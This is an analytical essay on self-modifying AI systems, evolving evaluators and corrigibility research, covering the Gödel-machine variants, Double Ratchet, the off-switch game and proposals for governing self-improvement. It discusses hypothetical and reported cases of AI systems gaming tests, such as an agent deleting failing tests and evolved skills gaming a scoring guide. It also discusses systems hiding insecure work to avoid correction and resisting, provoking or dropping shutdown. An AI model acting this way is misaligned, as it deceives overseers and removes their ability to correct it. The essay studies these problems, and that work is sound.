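The algorithm compares the average reward since the latest surviving checkpoint with the average since the checkpoint before it, or since the beginning if there is none. If the more recent average is higher, the changes made after the latest checkpoint survive and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it restores the policy from before those changes, deletes the checkpoint and repeats the comparison for the previous one. Once it stops, the average reward from each surviving checkpoint to the present is higher than the average from the one before it.

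Suppose a system earns 1 point an hour for 100 hours. After a checkpoint it makes change A, and earns 2 points an hour for the next 50 hours. After another checkpoint it makes change B, and earns 1.5 points an hour for 50 more hours. Its average since the checkpoint before B is 1.5, which is lower than its average of 1.75 since the checkpoint before A, so the algorithm undoes B. The algorithm keeps A because 1.75 is higher than the average over all 200 hours, which is 1.375 (275 points in total).

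B had done better than the original policy, so a gate that compared it only with that policy would have kept it. The algorithm can also remove a change long after the system made it. If A had made the system more likely to adopt harmful changes later, the reward lost through those changes would also lower the average since A. Schmidhuber and colleagues designed the method to do this because early changes affect which later changes a system makes and how well they work. The method also counts the time the system spends learning and testing, so it may remove a change that brings slightly more reward but takes far too long to find.

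A slow decline in the measured reward would eventually show up in these averages, even if no single change had a noticeable effect. But the system runs only once, so it has a single record of what followed each change and can't determine whether the change caused it. Suppose the system above keeps A and then earns only 0.5 points an hour for 200 hours on much harder tasks. The average since A falls to about 0.92, below the lifetime average of about 0.94. The algorithm then undoes A, even though A may have been helping.

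Luck can also keep a useless or harmful change in place. Suppose the system earns 1 point an hour for 100 hours, makes a useless change, and then happens to earn 20 points in the next ten hours before returning to 1 an hour. The average since the change will stay slightly above the lifetime average as long as reward stays at that rate. If the change instead lowers later reward to 0.99 points an hour, the algorithm will take about 1,000 hours to detect the loss. The statistical gates handle this better because they require evidence that luck would rarely produce.

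The timing of the checkpoints can also be a weakness. Schmidhuber and colleagues let the modifiable policy influence when the algorithm runs, because there is no good general way to predict how long a reward will take to arrive. This lets a system wait for slow benefits, but presumably it could also let the system delay a check that would undo its recent changes. So designers who use the method for control would probably want to set the schedule themselves.

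The algorithm would not have helped in the six-task example if its reward had been the time-limited score. Reward would have come faster after each update, so the algorithm would have kept all three updates. It also wouldn't help with a coding agent that earns reward for solved problems and gradually stops refusing harmful requests. When the algorithm does undo a change, it restores only the policy, so if the changed version had deleted a user's files, they would still be gone.

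## Should the criterion stay fixed or be revised as the system improves?

The success-story algorithm can compare the reward before and after a change only if a point is worth the same at both times. The other safeguards against slow decline also need a fixed reference, such as a score or a saved first version. But a criterion that suits the first version of a system may be useless for the five-hundredth, and some recent systems revise their criteria as they improve.

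### Outgrowing a test

A test is saturated when systems score so high on it that it no longer separates better ones from worse ones. Once the coding agent passes all 200 of its tests, its gate can't accept any more rewrites.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes a search for an agent that writes scientific papers, in which an automated reviewer accepted or rejected each version's papers. In a run where the reviewer never changed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers. The papers were probably still far from perfect, since the reviewer agreed with human decisions on other papers only 78% of the time. But once it accepted every paper, the reviewer could no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones.

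A fixed evaluator can also be too weak to judge the changes it is given. An evaluator that only reads a proposed code change may miss a bug that a better one would find by applying the change to a copy of the code. As a self-modifying system becomes more skilful, it can make subtler mistakes and find more ways to exploit its tests. The same skill would help it detect these problems, but a fixed evaluator does not improve with the system.

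### Judging an agent by its descendants

Another complaint is that a test of current performance doesn't measure how well an agent can improve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied coding agents that rewrite their own code. Two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, chose which agents to develop further mainly by the agents' own benchmark results. These measures correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with an agent's long-term capacity for self-improvement.

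The Huxley-Gödel Machine looks at an agent's whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It estimates the clade's promise as

(tests passed by the agent and its descendants) / (tests taken by the agent and its descendants).

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its three descendants pass 28, 27 and 25. Agent B passes only 25, but its descendants pass 30, 33 and 36. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, passes 110 of 200 tests, or 55%, and B's passes 124, or 62%. A search guided by the agents' own scores would rank A higher as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would rank B higher.

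At each step, the machine either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on a single task. To choose a parent, it draws a random pass rate for each agent from those that the clade's results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. When there are few results, the range of plausible rates is wide, so the agent sometimes gets picked. The machine chooses agents to test in a similar way, but uses each agent's own results. Strong agents are therefore tested more and count for more in their clade's average. This brings the average closer to the performance of the clade's best member, which is what matters.

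When the budget runs out, the machine returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its pass rate, such as a value that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability. An agent that has passed five out of five tests gets an estimate of about 0.61, and one that has passed 90 out of 100 gets about 0.84.

The clade measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the capacity for self-improvement on the two benchmarks. Part of this advantage is expected because the measure already includes descendants' results. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent reached 56.67%, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the two earlier methods, and the search used 2.38 times less computing time. One of the earlier methods hit repeated errors after using 45% of its budget, so the comparison with it is less informative. The machine also used the small model GPT-5 mini to develop an agent that, when run on GPT-5,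 matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to each clade's true promise could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent counts, that tests are repeatable, that every rewrite uses one unit of the budget and that proofs use none. The last assumption removes one of the Gödel machine's main practical difficulties.

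The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps the criterion fixed. It still seeks a final agent with the highest average success on a fixed set of tasks, and changes only how the search chooses which agents to produce descendants from. The mismatch is therefore an argument against choosing parents by their immediate scores, as a gate does when it keeps only candidates that beat the current version. The clade measure can't help with saturated tests, and a more efficient search may also find flaws in its tests sooner.

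### What can go wrong when the evaluator changes

A new criterion is needed when the system has saturated its tests or outgrown its reviewers. But as Pu and colleagues point out, when a system revises its evaluation criteria as well as itself, higher scores may reflect a change in what the criteria measure.

Suppose the coding agent is allowed to remove tests that it considers unfair. If it passes 150 of 200 tests and removes 40 of the 50 that it fails, its score rises from 75% to almost 94% (150 of 160) without any change to the program. A gradual change could be harder to spot. An agent that has become careless about security might write new tests that ignore security. Each later version would then score well on tests written by a version with the same fault, so the decline would not show in the scores.

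The experiments with the paper writer show how misleading such scores can be. The writer had a 100% acceptance rate in the run with the fixed reviewer and about 90% in a run where the reviewer improved, but each rate came from that run's own reviewer. The fixed reviewer agreed with human decisions 78% of the time and the improved one 95% (with a wide margin of error), so the higher acceptance rate came from the worse reviewer.

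In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an evolving evaluator loses its reference points. Their system, Double Ratchet, develops an agent's skills together with the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each for a particular kind of fault. The system selects combinations that agree with ten reference examples and with the consensus on a larger set of unlabelled outputs. It then audits the metric against a separate, held-out reference set.

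When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the reference examples, the metric collapsed into a detector that detected nothing meaningful. Consensus alone protects poorly against this collapse, because a detector that never finds a fault is perfectly consistent. The metric did not collapse when they instead removed the procedure for creating, revising and retiring detectors.

With its safeguards in place, Double Ratchet used its evolved metric to improve performance on programming, database queries and report writing. The gains were between 88% and 110% of those the same skill-building process achieved with correct answers or the best available scoring guide.

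Despite the safeguards, some evolved skills gamed the scoring guide for reports, which a separate judge detected. With one detector added, another judge preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. The system recovered because part of the evaluation had stayed fixed while the system evolved.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

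The Red Queen Gödel Machine, introduced in June 2026, gives a fixed reference a formal role. Its name comes from the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. The machine keeps an archive of workspaces, each with the code for a task agent, an evaluator and a meta-agent that edits the workspace. The meta-agent can rewrite all of this code, including its own, but not the software that runs the search and records the scores. The search proceeds as follows:

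1. One evaluator scores all the task agents and stays unchanged until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agents create new workspaces, with new task agents and evaluators.
3. The machine tests these evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
4. At the checkpoint, the evaluator with the best cautious estimate on the anchor takes over. The current evaluator wins ties.
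5. If the evaluator changes, the machine deletes every score that depended on the old one. It rescores an old agent only if the search returns to it.

The deletion matters because a writer that gets nine out of ten papers accepted by a lenient reviewer may be worse than one that gets six out of ten accepted by a strict reviewer. In a run without deletion, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new reviewer took over, so the search still mostly followed the old reviewer's judgements.

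To save computation, each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the previous one. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations, the machine redoes at most 24,576. Rescoring everything after each evaluation could take about 75 million evaluations.

If the machine measures performance on the anchor exactly, every new evaluator does better on it than the last. If it estimates performance from samples, each estimate may be off by up to η, so a new evaluator can be worse than the old one by up to 2η. If η is 3 percentage points, five unlucky replacements could lower accuracy by 30 points. Errors can therefore build up in the evaluators, as they can in the agents.

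The main experiments compared the machine with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluators stayed fixed. Each method had one main run for each kind of task.

| Test | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (28 large programming tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (166 programming tasks) | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
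| Average mark for proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming gains are only two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. The gain for papers is much larger, but one of the four reviewers had evolved in the same run as the writer. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7% and 43.7%, so most of the advantage remains. No human expert judged the papers, and the reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 5%.

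The proof panel also included a grader from the winning run. The other two graders gave the evolved prover an average of 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the prover from the fixed-evaluator run. A human-designed prover scored 4.08.

In another experiment, the machine changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the machine added obstacles to the robot's path on a preset schedule. The selected agents then had to write reward functions for jumping. They produced a robot that jumped in all five runs with obstacles and in three of the five without. Designers can therefore make a criterion harder over time without letting the system decide how it changes.

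### Did better reviewers produce better coders?

On DeepSWE, the machine replaced its code reviewer 11 times, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* credits the reviewers with guiding the search towards a stronger coder. But the best coder appeared after only three replacements. Every reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, so those reviewers' verdicts contained very little information. Most of the accepted changes were to code that the coder shared with the reviewer. The coder may have benefited from these changes directly, or the two extra tasks it solved may have been luck.

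The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of passing ones.

The reviewers may be this strict partly because the machine also gives them credit for rejecting patches that earlier reviewers accepted. It collects these patches each time a reviewer is replaced. This makes sense if the old reviewer mostly accepted bad work, but most of the patches it accepted on DeepSWE had passed the tests, so the machine was partly rewarding reviewers for rejecting correct patches.

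The same method was better justified in the experiment with papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator run agreed with human decisions on 88% of human-written papers, more than any other reviewer tested. But it accepted papers written by AI agents 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Testing against the anchor couldn't detect this bias because the anchor contained only human-written papers.

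One reviewer was selected for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. It then accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human-written papers, but it agreed with human decisions less often, 80% of the time. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and no one had established whether they were.

### Is the anchor a fixed criterion one level up?

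The Red Queen Gödel Machine still has a fixed criterion, but one that applies to evaluators. The designers choose the anchor and the rule for promoting evaluators, and the agents cannot change either. The evaluator that scores a coder or a writer may change completely, as long as its replacement does better by the fixed criterion.

Moving the fixed criterion up a level reduces the amount of grading people have to do. They can't grade every new proof an agent writes, but they can grade a few hundred old ones and use those grades to select a grader. Similarly, designers of the coding agent could let it write new tests and adopt the tests only if they catch the bugs in a fixed collection of faulty programs.

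The anchor can go out of date too. If it contains N equally weighted examples and the machine measures performance exactly, each new evaluator must get at least one more example right than the last, so there can be at most N replacements. An anchor of 100 graded proofs allows at most 100 replacements before it is saturated. It can also miss new kinds of failure, as it did with AI-written papers. The designers could replace the anchor, but they would need a standard for judging whether the new one was better. That standard might need replacing later, and so on.

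This regress is less serious than it looks, because every working system has a finite number of levels. At the top is either a standard that nobody revises or people who decide without a written rule. Control depends on whether the highest fixed level is easier to get right than the levels below it. Graded proofs probably meet this condition better than a formula for good mathematics would. It is less clear that a fixed collection of examples would be enough for code security or research quality.

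Selecting reviewers by their anchor scores can also make the anchor a less reliable test. The DeepSWE archive held 82 versions, so the system chose the best of at most 82 reviewers. A much longer search could find reviewers that scored well by accident or by learning the anchor's peculiarities, which is Goodhart's law applied to the choice of reviewers. The audit set in Double Ratchet offers some protection, as long as the system doesn't select metrics by their audit results.

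The evidence therefore favours revising the everyday tests while keeping a separate reference that the system can't revise, but it doesn't show that any particular reference will remain adequate.

### Limiting how fast goals may change

Another way to allow revision is to limit its speed. Like Omohundro, Goertzel (2024) argues in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* that advanced systems would find ways around parts that designers had made unchangeable, for example by persuading or bribing people to change them. He proposes giving a system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change.

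Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal requires each change over a period of length N to be smaller than the previous one by a constant factor:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)), with c < 1.

For example, d could be the percentage of decisions on which two sets of goals disagree. If the first change affects 5% of decisions and c is 0.8, the total change can never exceed

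5 + 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.8² + … = 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25%.

Goertzel connects this to the contraction mapping theorem. If a rule brings any two points closer together by at least a constant factor, repeating it from any starting point leads to the same final point. He treats the system's condition as a probability distribution over its possible states and argues that the metagoal would, on average, make this distribution converge in the same way. He presents the argument as a sketch, without a full proof or experiment.

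The metagoal makes one system's successive changes smaller, which falls short of the theorem's requirement that two different systems become more alike. One system could settle on making paperclips and another on making thumbtacks, and both would satisfy the metagoal. The stronger condition would have a drawback for designers as well as benefits, because if every starting point led to the same final state, the goals they originally wrote would make no difference in the long run.

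Goertzel expects random influences to keep the goals from settling completely, so small changes would continue. These could add up unnoticed because the metagoal compares the present goals only with recent ones, whereas the Goal Drift Index compares them with the first version.

He lists several other ways the argument could fail. The system might give the metagoal too little attention, or later rewrites might weaken its influence. Rare events could cause sudden large changes. The distance measure might also leave out the differences that matter most, so the goals would appear stable while drifting in some other respect.

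A second kind of metagoal allows goals to change at a moderate pace. The designers set a target for how much the goals could plausibly vary within a given period, and the metagoal moves the system closer to that target each time. This suits a world where the original goals may become outdated. But Goertzel's formulation would also push an unusually stable system towards more variation, and it doesn't limit the total change over many periods.

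Goertzel also considers letting the system revise the metagoal and the distance measure, as long as those revisions keep shrinking too. This brings back the regress, because his analysis then relies on a "super-metric" that stays fixed and that the system itself doesn't use. The argument works only if changes that look smaller by the system's current measure are also smaller by the super-metric, and he doesn't prove that they are. For example, a coding agent might gradually come to treat the difference between secure and insecure programs as unimportant. Its goals would then change less and less by its own measure, even as its users saw them move further from what they wanted.

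## Does a fixed criterion leave people able to correct the system?

When users see that the coding agent has become careless about security, they will want its designers to change the criterion. But the reasoning that leads a system to keep a good criterion also leads it to keep a bad one, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an advanced system would by default have reason to resist such a change.

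### A correction judged by the old criterion

Suppose the agent's criterion counts finished programs, and the designers discover that most of these programs are insecure. The agent has 100 days of work left. Unchanged, it would finish 100 programs a day, 20 of them secure. With a corrected criterion it would finish 70 a day, all secure. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Finished programs (old criterion) | Secure programs (new criterion) |
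|---|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Accept the correction | 7,000 | 7,000 |

The designers would gain 5,000 secure programs from the correction. But if the agent plans ahead like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it judges the correction by the old criterion and counts it as a loss of 3,000 programs. By that criterion, the agent would do better to prevent the correction, for example by hiding the insecure programs, even if this took 29 days.

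Telling the agent that its designers made a mistake doesn't help. Soares and colleagues point out that a system can know its designers intended a different goal and still judge the change by its current one. In the worst case, it might act on the intended goal only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction.

The conflict arises only in systems that can consider ways to avoid correction. A simple program stops when someone presses the stop button, because it can't plan to disable the button or write a successor without one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers can likewise replace its benchmark between rounds, and nothing in the loop calculates how much the change would lower performance on the old benchmark.

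Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of adding a penalty for deceiving people. The agent would still gain by misleading its designers, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They consider a system that runs such a search badly designed, even if the search is likely to fail.

### Five conditions and a button

Soares and colleagues study correction in its simplest form, a button that shuts the agent down. The designers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

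- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds subsystems and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it does its normal work.

The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and someone has a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent can give up 1 point of work to mislead people, which lets it lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

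| Reward for shutting down | Leave people alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward is too low, the agent gains by discouraging people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by provoking them into pressing it, perhaps by deliberately causing harm. Only a reward close to the value of normal work removes both incentives, and that value changes as the agent's prospects change.

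### Why indifference doesn't reach successors

Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. Let N be the utility of normal work and S the utility of shutting down. After action a, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The agent now expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any work to influence whether they do. It still shuts down when told to, because f(a) depends only on what it did before the button was pressed.

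The adjustment also removes the agent's reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Suppose it has to choose between two rewrites of its own code. One keeps the shutdown routine and has an N of 100 and an S of 0. The other drops the routine to run slightly faster, and has an N of 100.1 and an S of −1,000. For the faster rewrite, f is 100.1 + 1,000 = 1,100.1, and adding this to S gives 100.1. The agent therefore values the faster rewrite at 100.1 even if someone presses the button, and chooses it over the safe one at 100. Soares and colleagues prove that it would make this choice however small the gain in N and however large the loss in S.

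Indifference can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. In another of their examples, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. The agent can instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. It values every plan by what happens when the button is not pressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 points and builds it.

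They think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. The problem with successors seems harder to them, because compensating the agent for lost shutdown value is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids that problem, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and accept bad gambles. Designers also can't simply require the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour at any cost, since it might then waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

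*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) comes closer to what a self-modifying system needs. It adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proves, in a mathematical model, that the layer keeps the agent open to correction in a large set of non-hostile worlds. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key parts, which should discourage them from removing it when they rewrite themselves. A hostile world may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

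### Asking because the goal is uncertain

An agent might accept correction more readily if it saw it as information about its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

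Suppose the proposed action is a rewrite that is worth either 10 or −10 to the human, while switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's confidence that the rewrite is good | Act at once | Ask a human who never errs | Ask a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the human never errs, a robot does at least as well by asking her as by acting on its own, and it does better if it has any doubt. It keeps its off switch because a press would stop it from doing something harmful. But the advantage of asking shrinks from 4 points to 0.1 as the robot's confidence rises from 60% to 99%. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that is more than 95% confident does better by bypassing her.

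Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and even defend it in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Designers therefore need to know what a robot believes about them to predict whether it will ask.

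A system's incentive to accept correction fades as it becomes more confident about what people want. This is a serious objection for self-improving systems, because learning is part of what they do. The confidence is harmless if the system has understood people correctly, but a system that is confident and wrong is dangerous because it has little reason to accept the correction it needs.

Making a system uncertain also doesn't determine how it should resolve that uncertainty. Soares and colleagues imagine a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose designers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about what satisfies people but treats the instruction to maximise satisfaction as settled, so that instruction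 is the fixed criterion, and the designers can't correct it.

The basic game has a single robot and no successors, but its logic suggests when a robot would pass deference on to a successor. A robot that is 60% confident in its judgment gains by building a successor that asks people, while one that is 99% confident and expects people to err 5% of the time gains by building a successor that doesn't. Deference therefore lasts through a series of rewrites only if each version is unsure enough, or expects people to err rarely enough, to gain by having the next one ask.

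### Putting deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right, so that it doesn't depend on uncertainty. His agent has five objectives, in descending order of weight:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible side effects.
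5. Do the task.

The weights ensure that the agent can't make up for a breach of deference by doing better on lower-priority objectives. Suppose they are 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without approval moves the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 16 points. The most the agent could gain from truthfulness, fewer side effects and the task together is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so it waits for approval.

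Nayebi proves that in a game with a single decision, the best policy always waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells the truth. This holds whatever the agent and the human each know, and even if the human makes mistakes. But he also shows that a system can be correctable and still do harm, or be beneficial without being correctable. To prove that people benefit on average, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever she should expect its action to do worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. The first assumption is hard to meet if she has to judge a rewrite she can't follow, which is the situation that worries Conitzer.

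Nayebi extends the result to several rounds, with objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. His limit on the chance of any failure in T rounds includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹,

where γ is the discount factor. This resembles the growth that Tětek and colleagues found for agents that choose slightly badly.

The theorem also requires each safety margin, the amount by which a safety objective outweighs the objectives below it, to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is roughly the sum of all five weights. The margin for side effects is always smaller than the weight on side effects, and B is more than 4.5 times that weight, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 0.1. An agent with so low a γ gives a reward three steps away less than a thousandth of its full weight, and the limit on failure grows more than tenfold with each further round. An actual agent might do far better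 than this worst case, but the theorem offers little assurance about a system that plans ahead through hundreds of rewrites.

Successors obey because Nayebi defines creating a successor as an action that copies the five objectives exactly. His theorem assumes that this rule holds, and he recommends building it into the system. If an attacker overwrites the objectives, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever break the conditions. People can still check its behaviour efficiently over a limited number of steps, much as Moser and colleagues' gate checks a candidate within a time limit.

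With such objectives, a system's tendency to keep its criterion would help its designers. A realistic agent whose criterion put deference first would have reason to pass deference on to its successors, just as the chess agent had reason to keep playing chess. But it would pass on deference only as the criterion defined it, and Nayebi acknowledges that learning accurate measures of the five objectives remains difficult. For example, a system could learn to ask for approval in a way that always gets people to grant it.

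### Fixed for the system or fixed for everybody

Designers can stop a system from editing its criterion and still be able to edit the criterion themselves. They can also give up that ability, for example by making the system run only with the original test files and destroying every means of replacing them. Both arrangements fix the criterion, but people can correct it later only under the first.

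The system's aim is easiest to predict when nobody can change the criterion, because people know what it will favor in ten years, whoever is in charge. They can still stop the system if they have kept an off switch, but they can't correct a mistake in the criterion, and the same faulty criterion would still apply after a restart. They can steer the system only through other inputs, such as its tasks and computing budget.

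If the designers can change the criterion but the system can't, the system's aim is predictable only until the designers change it, so outsiders also have to predict what the designers will do. But the designers can correct mistakes and keep their strongest means of steering the system. This works only if the system doesn't resist, which is why the off-switch game and the ordered objectives matter here. If nobody can change the criterion, the system has much less to resist, although it may still try to avoid being switched off.

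The argument for preventing designers from changing the criterion is that anyone who can correct it can also corrupt it. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research inside laboratories have insider-level access to code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Requiring several independent people to approve any change to the criterion would reduce this risk while still allowing mistakes to be fixed, which seems better than letting nobody change it.

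### Can people ever have full control?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the paper about systems that change their goals to win allies, has argued that people can never fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is a paradox about a system that obeys every order. If someone orders it to disobey, it can obey only by disobeying, so no system can obey every possible order. His wider case rests on how hard it is to predict, explain and verify the behaviour of systems more intelligent than people.

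The paradox matters little for correction, because people who want to stop a system or replace its criterion don't need it to obey every possible order, and the order "stop" contains no contradiction. The difficulty of verification is a stronger argument. Nayebi concludes from his impossibility result that designers have to restrict the kinds of agent they build, accept statistical guarantees, or combine incentives with detection and response.

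Yampolskiy's supporters could answer that small risks add up. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of making a system uncorrectable, the chance of this happening within 1,000 rewrites would be about 63%. This is a good reason to limit the number of rewrites between thorough checks, but it doesn't make control impossible, since designers may be able to lower the risk of each rewrite or restore an earlier version.

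### Who may change the criterion in AI research

As AI takes over more AI research, who decides what counts as an improvement has become a practical question. Jonathan Zittrain, a law and computer science professor interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), asks how anyone would know what counts as "better". He suggests that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition, and that systems a few generations later could then be quite different from the first.

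Most proposals give people a veto over changes to the system but say less about who may change the criterion. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a red line that an international group of scientists suggested in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper adds that it remains unclear what would make such approval meaningful.

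Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to build an automated AI researcher while "keeping humans in the self-improvement loop". He thinks the companies' voluntary frameworks may have to become mandatory safety standards, possibly involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Amar Ujala's *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा?* (2026) reports that later in September, OpenAI also proposed shared international standards and said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until people can do it safely.

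FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories and for safety standards that developers and governments coordinate. Under both companies' proposals, a laboratory would no longer be the only judge of whether its systems were safe, but it could still decide by itself what its research agents should count as an improvement, as long as the results met the shared standards.

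The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is trying to establish when stronger rules should apply, and is writing guidance with developers and researchers. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson looks for risk thresholds that separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

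A Chinese commentary in Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) proposes more specific tiers. Systems that optimise automatically towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. Those that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure would also face resource limits and compulsory external tests. Systems that carry out most of the research process would need a special licence and continuous audits, and unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement would in principle be illegal. No single system could control the whole loop, and humans would have to approve every major change before deployment.

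These tiers apply lighter rules to systems with a fixed goal. That makes sense if the goal keeps a system's task narrow, such as tuning one program for speed. It is less convincing for a coding agent that may rewrite all of its own code to raise a fixed score, because the agent could change its own structure as much as a system in a higher tier could.

Existing guidance tends to assume that people will be able to intervene. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, includes the ability to shut down or modify a system among its practical safety measures. The article recommends borrowing from financial regulation, which requires firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. A similar rule for self-modifying systems could require firms to name the person who may change the criterion and is accountable for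 the change.

In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports laws that would keep people in control of AI development in practice as well as in name. They also worry that fear of uncontrolled self-improvement could lead to rules against ordinary uses of AI in AI research.

Some developers want people to do less of the checking. Richard Socher's start-up Recursive Superintelligence launched in May 2026 with $650 million. According to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, it wants to automate the whole process of having ideas, carrying them out and validating the results. People can still write and change the criterion when validation is automatic. But if the system also designs the validation tests, people would need another way to notice that the criterion was wrong.
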